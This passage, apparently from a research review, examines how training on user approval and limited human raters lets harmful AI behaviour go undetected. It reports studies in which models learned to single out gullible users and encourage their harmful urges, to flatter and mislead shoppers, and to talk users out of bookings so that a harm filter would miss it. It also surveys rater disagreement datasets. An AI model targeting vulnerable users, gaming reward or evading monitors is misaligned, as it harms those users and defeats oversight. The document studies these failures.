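- Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

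At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. For the conversations about harmful urges, the researchers then made only a minority of users "gameable", meaning that they could give a harmful answer a thumbs-up. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their urges. It gave everyone else sensible advice, because encouraging their urges would have lowered its reward. The researchers had described the gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers left that description out. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

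Average ratings would hardly reveal this. Suppose ordinary users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time, while the 2% of users who are gameable give one to sensible advice half the time and to harmful encouragement 95% of the time. If the model starts giving harmful encouragement to only the gameable users, overall approval rises from 79.4% to 80.3%, which looks like a small improvement.

Reading conversations at random may not reveal the harm either. If one conversation in a hundred concerns a harmful urge, and 2% of those involve a gameable user, the harm appears in one conversation in 5,000. Someone who reads 1,000 random conversations has an 82% chance of finding no harmful ones.

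In Williams and colleagues' experiment, standard evaluations missed the harmful behaviour. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before. With 2% gameable users, the differences disappeared, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data made the results more misleading. Test scores improved, but the model still encouraged harmful urges, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

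The study used only simulated users, and the 2% is an assumption about users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less so. Simulated ratings may therefore make flattery look more rewarding than it is. But the targeting result requires only a small group of users who approve of harmful answers, and the Claude ratings suggest that such users exist.

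### Tests with newer models and real people

Liang, Hu and colleagues come closer to showing this effect with people in *RLHS* (2025). They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants. A larger language model played the customer and gave feedback, straight after the conversation for one version and after learning whether the purchase had met the customer's needs for the other. Two hundred online participants then each shopped with one of the versions. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it.

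| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not show which assistant was misleading and which was better. Among people who used the misleading assistant, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done. Standard benchmarks barely showed the problem either. Training on immediate feedback moved the model's average score on one set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.43.

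This study also has limits. The participants were paid to shop for products that met assigned requirements, and the feedback used in training came from a language model. Still, it avoids the main flaw in the QuALITY experiment, because the assistant could see the full product details and was able to answer truthfully.

Meta tested training on real users' reactions in Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts. The researchers added the model that predicts hearts to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, at two strengths, and compared the results in a live test with at least a million prompts per version. The stronger setting raised the number of hearts by 28% but lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16%. The milder one raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both.

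The model also learned to say goodbye more often, with the share of responses containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8% under the stronger setting. Messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, since people often gave one at the end of a chat. The model sometimes said it repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. The researchers could spot this easily by reading conversations and counting how often the word appeared. But both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question, and users are unlikely to rate a reply lower because it lacks one.

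*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing commercial chatbots, reports similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it after a concrete answer, so a model trained to predict their ratings scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward. They now use them as one of several scores for choosing among candidate answers, which reduces but does not remove the pressure to please users.

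Training on real users' reactions can clearly increase approval while making a model worse on other measures. The evidence that it also makes harmful errors harder for people to detect is weaker, because it comes from small models and paid participants. The effect isn't inevitable either, since Anthropic's preference model neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised disempowering replies.

### Giving raters more time, information and AI help

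One reply is that the raters in these experiments were badly equipped. With more time, better tools or an AI assistant to point out mistakes, they might catch the errors that remain after training.

More time can help raters. The reference labels for QuALITY came from people with no time limit, so careful readers can find the answers that hurried raters missed. It is less clear whether tools help. The programming raters could run the code, but the model had learned to pass the kinds of tests they would think to write.

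Telling raters the outcome worked very well in the shopping study, lowering the misleading assistant's average rating by more than a point. But most harms take longer to discover than a television's lack of 8K resolution.

AI assistance works only if people can tell when the assistant is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with several kinds of AI help. When they saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unassisted raters on the items the assistant got wrong. Showing them only search results, or a debate between two sides, avoided this problem but did not change their accuracy, possibly because they ignored the help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise concludes that it is hard to usefully help people judge an AI that is usually right.

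Help can also make an overseer too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this with language models as the overseers instead of people. They decided whether to accept an AI's work, with or without a detailed record of the steps behind it. The record lowered the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of good work they rejected from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items split evenly between good and flawed work, overseers with the record would catch 7 more flawed items but reject 105 more good ones, so the record is worth having only if accepting a flawed item does at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

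If only one item in 1,000 were flawed, there would be about 15,000 more false alarms for each additional error caught. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it concerned reduced false alarms by up to 32 points, so some of them come from how the overseer receives the information. Human raters may react differently, but the study shows why a test of assistance needs to include good work as well as flawed work.

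Even a good assistant may become less useful if its verdicts are used in training, because the model is then rewarded for errors that both the rater and the assistant miss. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

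## Studies with about a hundred raters per item: DICES and PluriHarms

In the experiments with reading questions and shopping, every item had a correct answer. Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful is often less clear, and people may disagree about it. Most studies collect too few judgements of each item to show much about this disagreement. Two datasets, DICES and PluriHarms, contain about a hundred per item, all from paid raters, not users.

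### Early disagreement about red-team attacks

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 US crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's AI assistants say harmful things, a practice known as red teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts and scored the success of each from 0 to 4. Three other paid reviewers then scored each of 1,000 sampled attempts on the same scale.

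Fleiss's kappa for the four people who scored each attempt was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as success and lower scores as failure. Part of that rise occurred because Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the scores, so it treats 3 versus 4 as the same disagreement as 0 versus 4. Excluding the attacker's own score gave the highest kappa, 0.55. If the reviewers judged about 35% of attempts successful, roughly the rate the attackers reported, two reviewers would still disagree on about one attempt in five at that kappa.

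The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and they doubted whether some of the crowdworkers knew enough to judge. For example, someone who knows no chemistry cannot tell whether a recipe for methamphetamine would work. With three reviewers per attempt, we cannot tell whether a two-to-one split means that one reviewer made a mistake or that a third of people would object.

### How DICES collected 104 ratings per conversation

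In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings at Google to tell such cases apart. DICES-350, the part they describe in most detail, contains 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers chose them so that about half already had an "unsafe" label. Unsafe replies are therefore far more common in the dataset than in ordinary use, so it can't be used to estimate how often they normally occur.

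The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The team then removed 19 raters, about 15% of the pool, for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation. A companion set, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from raters in India and the United States.

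Raters answered 16 safety questions about each reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the rating "unsafe", so the label is broader than "harmful". A reply that promotes a brand can get the same label as one that helps somebody commit violence. Of the 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

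Aroyo and colleagues compare how much raters within each racial or ethnic group agreed with one another, but they do not give a single kappa or alpha for the whole pool. The result depends on the statistic. Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did when agreement was measured by inter-rater reliability, the family of measures that includes kappa and alpha. When it was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed significantly more and multiracial raters significantly less. This second measure does not correct for chance, so a group that calls nearly everything safe can score high on it and low on the first, which may be why the two measures give different results. Neither measure shows whether one group flags more replies than another.

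### The crowd's verdict against the experts'

For each conversation in DICES-350, one of Google's in-house trust and safety experts also gave a reference label, which a pool of five experts checked. The majority of the 104 raters disagreed with this label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, the label was "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The reverse happened in only 4%.

Those two figures give the crowd's detection rate if we know how many conversations the experts called unsafe. Assuming it was half, as the sampling aimed for, the verdicts divide as follows:

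| Share of all conversations | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 20% | 4% |
| Crowd majority: safe | 30% | 46% |

The crowd's majority would then have detected 40% of the unsafe conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 8%. The detection rate depends on the assumed share of conversations that the experts called unsafe. It would be 25% if that share were 40%, and 50% if it were 60%. In all three cases the crowd would miss at least half of the unsafe conversations, although each verdict combines 104 ratings from people whom the researchers had screened for carelessness.

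Majority voting is part of the cause. A third of individual ratings were "unsafe", but under the same assumption only 24% of conversations got an unsafe majority, because many conversations had a sizeable minority of "unsafe" ratings, which majority voting discards.

The crowd was not necessarily wrong, though. The experts write Google's guidelines for raters and oversee its safety evaluations, so their label reflects company policy, which may be stricter than most people's sense of what is unsafe. But judging by DICES, a company that relied on a majority vote of its raters to catch breaches of its own policy would miss many of them.

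### Why three to five raters are too few

Annotation projects typically use three to five raters per conversation, as Aroyo and colleagues note. To see what this does to a contested item, suppose that 40% of a large pool would call a reply unsafe. The probability that at least three of five randomly chosen raters do so is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.4)^3(0.6)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.4)^4(0.6)+(0.4)^5 \approx 0.317$$

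A panel of five raters calls the reply unsafe about 32% of the time. Two such panels would disagree about 43% of the time, even if no rater ever changed their answer. With 104 raters, the chance of an unsafe majority falls below 2%.

| Share of the pool that would flag the reply | Majority of 3 flags it | Majority of 5 flags it | At least 1 of 5 flags it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 41% |
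| 20% | 10% | 6% | 67% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 99% |

A small panel is adequate when nearly everyone agrees, but it is bad at distinguishing a reply that 10% of people object to from one that 40% object to. When the true share is 40%, the standard error of the estimated share is about 22 percentage points with five raters and about 5 points with 104.

Small panels can also leave out whole demographic groups. A panel of five raters drawn at random from the 104 in DICES-350 would contain no Black rater 28% of the time and no multiracial rater 51% of the time. If a reply harms mainly one group, the chance that anyone on the panel notices depends on who is drawn.

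Using a hundred raters per item removes the luck of which raters are picked, but not a bias that the raters share. Another hundred raters from the same pool would therefore probably have rated as safe most of the DICES-350 conversations that the first hundred did.

### PluriHarms: a hundred raters judging prompts

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed a dataset around borderline cases. They recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and each rated the same 150 items for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The scale used a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of a 100.

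The items in PluriHarms are prompts to a chatbot, and the raters never saw an AI's answer. This limits what the study can show about harmful outputs. For example, a question about how much of a drug to take is harmless as a prompt even if the chatbot replies with a fatal dose, while a request for bomb instructions looks dangerous even if the chatbot refuses. Li and colleagues chose prompts because they don't depend on any particular model and because safety filters are usually applied to prompts.

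For PluriHarms, researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing test prompts, ranging from completely benign (level 0) to unambiguously harmful (level 1). They selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, and 64% of those selected were at levels 0.4 to 0.6. The intended levels correlated only moderately with people's average ratings (0.59).

Disagreement was highest at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided raters was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A student, a nurse or someone in danger could send it, and the raters had to guess which. The researchers deliberately picked many borderline prompts, so the overall disagreement is a poor guide to how much raters would disagree about ordinary requests.

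Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts, such as the kind of harm they might lead to, accounted for 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. People with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings, as did heavy users of social media. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Race and ethnicity did not predict ratings by themselves.

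The figure for traits is low partly because of the study's design. A rater's age is the same for all 150 prompts, so age alone can predict only whether that person rates high or low in general, but most of the variation is between prompts. The researchers also found that raters with certain traits reacted more strongly to particular harms, such as harm to children, but these effects were small.

Raters in PluriHarms gave higher harm ratings to items linked to immediate, tangible dangers, such as crime or self-injury, than to items linked to psychological or social harm. If people judge AI outputs the same way, they will be least alert to the harms that tend to come from outputs they like, such as flattery. PluriHarms did not test outputs, so this result is only a reason to investigate that possibility.

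Li and colleagues argue that disagreement reflects people's differing values and that researchers should stop averaging it away as noise. Their significant trait effects show that some of the disagreement is systematic. But traits explain so little of it that most could come from either differences the survey didn't capture or raters answering inconsistently. Telling these apart would require asking the same person the same question twice, and the PluriHarms raters saw each prompt only once.

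### Would the same rater give the same answer twice?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to get around this by searching PluriHarms for prompts that resembled each other. They report two findings, both weaker than they appear: one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words, and filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

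Software that measures similarity of meaning found seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher read the pairs and judged three of them equivalent.

| "Equivalent" pair | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
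| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The 100-point swing comes from one person's ratings of one pair of prompts. It may reflect a real change of mind, but a misread prompt or a slip could also explain it. The prompts in each pair are also not clearly equivalent. One reactor prompt is about rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reasonable person might think the first sounds more like sabotage. Similarly, only one of the app prompts includes a statement that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses.

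Even so, across the three pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points, which is a lot for questions this similar. Two of the three averages hardly moved, as you'd expect if individual raters' errors went in both directions and cancelled out. The reactor average moved by 15 points, and adding raters wouldn't fix that, because the wording (or the difference in content) shifted many people's scores in the same direction.

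A more basic problem is that the 18.6% figure seems to add the results of two different filters. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters drawn from three pools: everyone, the more consistent half and the less consistent half. According to their appendix, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half, which nobody would do in practice, changed 11 verdicts. Together these make 28, or 18.7%.

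Ghafouri and colleagues' definition of consistency is also questionable. They sorted the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and called raters inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a theme compared with random sets of their own scores. But PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts on the same subject. The measure therefore penalizes a careful rater who gives a mild question about child safety a 10 and a request to harm a child a 90, while a rater who gives everything that mentions children a 90 looks perfectly consistent within that theme. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign that inconsistent raters are too permissive.

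The best evidence of instability comes from another dataset, PRISM, in which people scored AI answers and sometimes saw the same exchange more than once. One participant scored a plain greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the person probably had no real opinion to report. Because these cases were chosen for their inconsistency, they don't show how common it is. The researchers' estimates of that range from 20% to 55% of similar pairs, depending on which pairs they count.

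The reanalysis gives good reason to think that individual ratings are noisy, but poor evidence about how much the noise changes pooled verdicts. Its most useful suggestion is that a company could measure the noise directly, at little cost, by showing each rater 5% to 8% of items a second time, well apart from the first.

### Red-team studies with much higher agreement

Raters can agree closely about harm. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80, far above the kappas in Ganguli and colleagues' study. Twenty-six red teamers at Appen, a data-labelling company, wrote 726 prompts meant to draw illegal, deceptive or unethical answers from four models that accept both images and text. Seventeen other raters then judged the 2,904 responses, so each response received about 16 ratings.

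Several differences probably contributed to this result. The raters were trained, and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) describes them as native speakers of US English, while Aroyo and colleagues recruited the DICES raters for diversity. The raters also used one five-point scale with a definition for each level, such as "significant harm with long-lasting consequences" for 4. In DICES, a rater had 16 chances to call a reply unsafe. Finally, alpha can treat a 4 and a 5 as a minor disagreement, whereas Fleiss's kappa treats all disagreements as equal.

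The material also differed, because the prompts were overt attacks and a response usually either gave the attacker what they wanted or declined. It is easy to agree that working instructions for a crime are harmful and that a refusal is harmless, and PluriHarms had been built to avoid such clear cases. The four models also differed greatly. Raters found harm in about 62% of responses from Pixtral 12B, a model from the French company Mistral, and in about 11% from Claude Sonnet 3.5.

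Refusals alone can't explain the high alpha, because agreement was noticeably lower for Claude, which refused most often. Chance correction may explain the lower agreement, since alpha, like kappa, tends to be lower when few items are harmful. Refusals probably raise the overall alpha because they contrast sharply with other models' harmful answers, but there is little such contrast within a single model that mostly refuses.

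Ford and colleagues later gave the same prompts to the four models' successors, had 12 raters judge the responses, and analysed both rounds together. Raters' age and gender had no significant effect on their judgements, but with 29 or fewer raters, this is weak evidence that such effects don't exist. The team also acknowledges that the results may not hold for people from other cultures.

An alpha of 0.80 shows that trained people with similar backgrounds can largely agree when they apply a clear scale to blatant cases, but not that their ratings are correct.

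### Disagreement as error and as difference

There are two common ways to interpret disagreement about harm, and they lead to opposite advice about pooling.

On the first view, every output has a true level of harm, each rating is an estimate of it, and raters who differ from the rest have made mistakes. A company should then collect more ratings, average them and give less weight to people who often disagree with the rest, as Dawid and Skene's method does. The 5% of raters who gave very different scores to two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs fit this view well, since it is hard to imagine what value they were expressing.

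On the second view, an output can harm some people and not others, and ratings differ because raters have had different experiences. Aroyo and colleagues use demographic groups as a rough stand-in for experience, which is difficult to measure directly. If this view is right, an average leaves out who objected, which is the information the company most needs.

The two can be far apart. Suppose 100 people rate two replies, one of which insults a group with a coded phrase that few outsiders know, and 20 of the raters belong to that group.

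| | Flags from the 20 group members | Flags from the other 80 | Overall flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply A | 4 (20%) | 16 (20%) | 20% |
| Reply B | 18 (90%) | 2 (2.5%) | 20% |

Both replies pass a majority vote, and averaging the ratings doesn't distinguish them. But reply B is plainly insulting to the people it is about. Giving unusual raters less weight would make the problem worse, because the 18 group members would lose influence. The overall flag rate is useful only if the company records who flagged each reply.

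Repeating the question would help to separate the two explanations. If the flags on reply A were mostly careless, a different 20 people would flag it next week, whereas largely the same 18 would flag reply B again. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters may also disagree because they consistently understand the question differently, which repetition can't detect. One rater might judge whether a reply is offensive and another whether a criminal could use it. Neither is careless and they may share the same values, so the remedy is a clearer question.

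Breaking results down by group risks finding patterns that aren't there. DICES-350 has five racial and ethnic groups and 350 conversations, so comparing each group with the rest on every conversation would take 1,750 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about 88 would look significant by chance. Most groups also had only 21 to 25 members. A surprising split on one conversation is a reason to recruit more people from that group and ask again before treating the split as a finding.

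Some of the disagreement among raters is surely sincere and some is error, but the datasets don't show how much there is of each. Aroyo and colleagues write that separating the two needs more work. Treating sincere differences as error is the worse mistake, because a company may then never learn about a harm to a minority, however many ratings it collects. The opposite mistake wastes reviewers' time on replies that harmed nobody.

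### When the same score means different things

Raters who agree about an output may still give it different scores, because some people use only the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to tell whether a rater's scores carry information about severity, whatever part of the scale they use.

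Let *S* be a rater's score for an output, and let *U* be 1 if a reference label marks the output as unsafe and 0 if not. A rater who responds to severity should meet two conditions. Among outputs to which the rater gives a higher score, a larger share (or at least no smaller a share) should be unsafe:

$$P(U=1\mid S=s_1)\ \ge\ P(U=1\mid S=s_2)\quad\text{whenever } s_1>s_2$$

And unsafe outputs should reach any given score at least as often as safe ones do:

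$$P(S\ge s\mid U=1)\ \ge\ P(S\ge s\mid U=0)$$

Mishra and colleagues turn each condition into a measure between 0 and 1, then take the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either measure is low.

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 4, Ana uses only 0 and 4, while Ben uses only 0 and 2. For both of them, 80% of the outputs they score above zero are unsafe, compared with 5% of those they score 0. Both meet the conditions, and Ben's 2 is as strong a warning as Ana's 4. A company that counts only scores of 3 or more as flags would ignore all of Ben's warnings. If cautious scoring is more common in some cultures than others, that rule would exclude the warnings of whole groups.

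A company could instead learn what each score means when a particular rater or group gives it, if it has enough of their ratings and a reference label. Mishra and colleagues allow the reference to be either the verdict of trained raters who follow written guidelines or the judgement of the rest of the crowd, leaving out the rater being examined.

The choice of reference matters most for the group members who flagged reply B. If the reference is the rest of the crowd, reply B counts as safe, so the людей who recognised the insult would look unresponsive to severity. Mishra and colleagues suggest using their measures to select raters, and a company that did so with this reference might stop hiring the people it needs to catch such insults. Using trained raters as the reference avoids this problem only if whoever wrote their guidelines already knew what the phrase meant.

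## Harms that few raters recognise: disability and mental health

If most raters would miss a harm, a company can hire people who know it well. In the earlier example, only the nurses, 5% of the raters, could see the danger, so a panel of nurses would presumably catch it. Researchers have tried this by asking disabled people to judge answers about disability and psychiatrists to judge answers about mental health. Both groups noticed problems that other people overlook, but members of each group often disagreed with one another about which answers were harmful.

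### How DisaBench was made

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) presents a set of test prompts for finding AI answers that harm disabled people. The three researchers, who all work at Microsoft, began with five online workshops in which more than 100 disabled people described what went wrong when they used chatbots. Disabled contributors and red teamers then sorted the problems into twelve categories. The disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't find meaningful, even if it was easy to measure.

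The team wrote 175 prompts, with at least ten in each category. Of these, 94 are adversarial, such as a request for reasons why people with learning disabilities should not be teachers. The other 81 are ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Three models (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4) answered every prompt, for a total of 525 responses.

Four raters judged the responses. All had experience of disability, between them covering limited mobility, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision. Two of the four labelled each response "harmful" or "safe" without knowing which model had written it. If they disagreed, a fifth person decided. The raters included the three authors, who had also defined the harms.

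### Agreement on different kinds of harm

The two raters gave the same verdict on 73% of responses, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31. The published totals imply that both raters flagged 67 responses and only one rater flagged another 143. So both raters flagged only 32% of the responses that at least one of them flagged.

Agreement varied with the kind of harm. The table covers the six categories for which Kim and colleagues discuss agreement. The examples for identity and erasure are invented, and the one for pity comes from a social media comment collected for *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024).

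| Kind of harm | Meaning | Example | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm | Instructions that are unsafe for someone with the user's disability | Telling a blind cook to touch a hot pan to check an egg | Among the highest |
| Stereotyping and mocking | Reinforcing a stereotype | Agreeing that an amputation leaves a person "less than whole" | Among the highest |
| Identity | Encouraging people to hide a disability | Advising an autistic employee to fake eye contact so that nobody notices | Raters split on 33% |
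| Denial of human rights | Excluding people from rights or services | Listing reasons why people with visual impairments should not vote | Raters split on 33% |
| Erasure | Ignoring a disability when it matters | Planning a walking tour for someone who has mentioned using a wheelchair | Kappa 0.18 |
| Pity and glorification | Treating disability as a tragedy, or ordinary life with one as heroic | Calling someone brave for living with a disability | Kappa 0.09 |

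A kappa of 0.09 is compatible with fairly high raw agreement, so it doesn't necessarily mean the raters were guessing. If, of the 33 responses to the pity prompts, both raters flagged 2, each flagged 5 that the other didn't, and neither flagged 21, they would agree 70% of the time and kappa would be 0.09. With so few responses, the standard error of kappa is at least 0.17. The data therefore can't show that pity is more contested than erasure, and they are only weak evidence that either is more contested than the average category.

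Kim and colleagues found that raters using the same written guidance agreed about physical harm but not about pity and erasure. They argue that this reflects real disagreement among disabled people. That may be true, but the guidance may also have been clearer about physical dangers, such as hot pans, than about pity. Four raters are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### What experience adds

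Some of these harmful outputs look like good answers. One prompt in DisaBench comes from someone who feels unsafe leaving the house and asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A thorough list answers the question but also reinforces the fear. A rater who has lived with agoraphobia is more likely to see the problem than one who is checking whether the answer is complete. The user might also miss it and could well give the list a thumbs-up.

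When the DisaBench raters scored how harmful each prompt was, they gave the highest scores to categories close to their own disabilities. Some raters scored much more severely than others, with median scores ranging from 2 to 4 out of 5, but they ranked the categories in almost the same order.

The fifth person, who settled the disputes, knew red teaming but had no lived experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the harm, but they give no figures for that comparison. The overall gap was modest. The fifth person judged 57 of the 143 disputed responses (40%) harmful. The equivalent figure for the original raters is 50%, because exactly one of the two had flagged each disputed response. One person's verdicts can't show much about lived experience in general. This arrangement also gave the final say on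 every disputed response to someone without the experience that Kim and colleagues consider necessary.

Phutane and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared larger groups. They recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate social media comments, 175 of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 not. On a ten-point scale of ableism, disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average of 7.15, and non-disabled raters 6.19. Both groups gave the other comments about 2.2. The disabled raters therefore distinguished the two kinds of comment more sharply, rather than rating everything more harshly.

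The researchers found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people complained about them, which gives disabled raters some advantage. The non-disabled raters also noticed much of the harm, so this blind spot is milder than the one in the nurses example.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the harmful responses in DisaBench, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. Neither flagged any outside the stereotyping category. Both tools mainly look for overt abuse. Kim and colleagues report no test of a language model given their own definitions.

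Language models can also flag harmless comments as ableist. In the tests by Phutane and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rated ableist comments higher than disabled people did (8.23), but it also gave the harmless comments 3.62. One of those comments warned readers that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism. Claude gave it 6.6 for ableism, while disabled raters gave it 1.33.

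### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Mental health harms might seem easier to rate, because psychiatrists share training and a professional literature. The three psychiatrists who scored 360 AI answers for Jafari and colleagues also spent 90 minutes beforehand discussing the scales and practising on examples. They used eight five-point scales, two for potential harm and six for qualities such as empathy, correctness and relevance.

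For all the scales together, the intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.269. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that about 27% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between the answers. That figure is probably a little too high, because pooling the scales also counts differences between them as agreement, such as when all three psychiatrists give higher scores for relevance than for boundaries. The eight separate figures average only 0.21.

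Averaging several psychiatrists' scores gives a more stable result. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* similar raters is

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

This gives 0.525 for three raters when *r* is 0.269. But on the least reliable scale, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", *r* was 0.087, and reaching 0.75, which researchers commonly call excellent, would require averaging the ratings of 32 psychiatrists. That average would be a stable measure of psychiatrists' overall opinion, even if they were split into two camps.

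The boundaries scale measured how clearly an answer explained the AI's limits and recommended professional help. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

In interviews afterwards, C reported giving high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. C thought this was essential because a chatbot has no information about how isolated its users are or whom else they can consult. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

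Jafari and colleagues conclude that A and C disagreed about values and had not misunderstood the instructions. But the scale may have contributed to the disagreement. It described a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role. An answer with no disclaimer that stayed well away from diagnosis fitted neither description, so C could reasonably give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer and A reward its restraint.

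### What a negative alpha means

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The −0.203 for the boundaries scale therefore means that the psychiatrists disagreed about 20% more than they would have if someone had shuffled all their scores at random among the answers. This can happen when each rater keeps to a different part of the scale. If rater A gives 100 answers a 4 and rater C gives the same answers a 2, they disagree every time. After shuffling, about half the answers would get two matching scores. The actual disagreement is about twice the expected disagreement, so alpha is close to −1.

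Alpha can be negative even when no psychiatrist liked the answers another disliked. In the example, A and C don't rank any answer above another, so their rankings can't be opposite. In the real data, the intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly above zero, which suggests that the psychiatrists agreed a little about which answers were better but used very different standards.

### Clinical priorities and high stakes

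The interviews linked these standards to different ideas of good care. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest average score, 4.19. Rater B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat. Rater C, who averaged 3.64, emphasised the user's culture and circumstances.

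If an answer gives a suicidal user a crisis number and little else, one rater might pass it because it does no direct harm. Another might mark it down for being cold, and a third for assuming that the user can and will call.

These explanations are plausible, but the psychiatrists gave them after they had finished scoring. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so differences in their scores may reflect the person rather than the approach. Part of the description of C may also be backwards. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the most potential for harm because C gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, but on the scales as printed, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists used those scales, C thought the answers were less dangerous than the other psychiatrists did, and objected mainly to their lack of warmth and disclaimers.

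The psychiatrists tended to disagree most where a bad answer could do the most damage. Their scores deviated from their average by 0.602 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit disorder.

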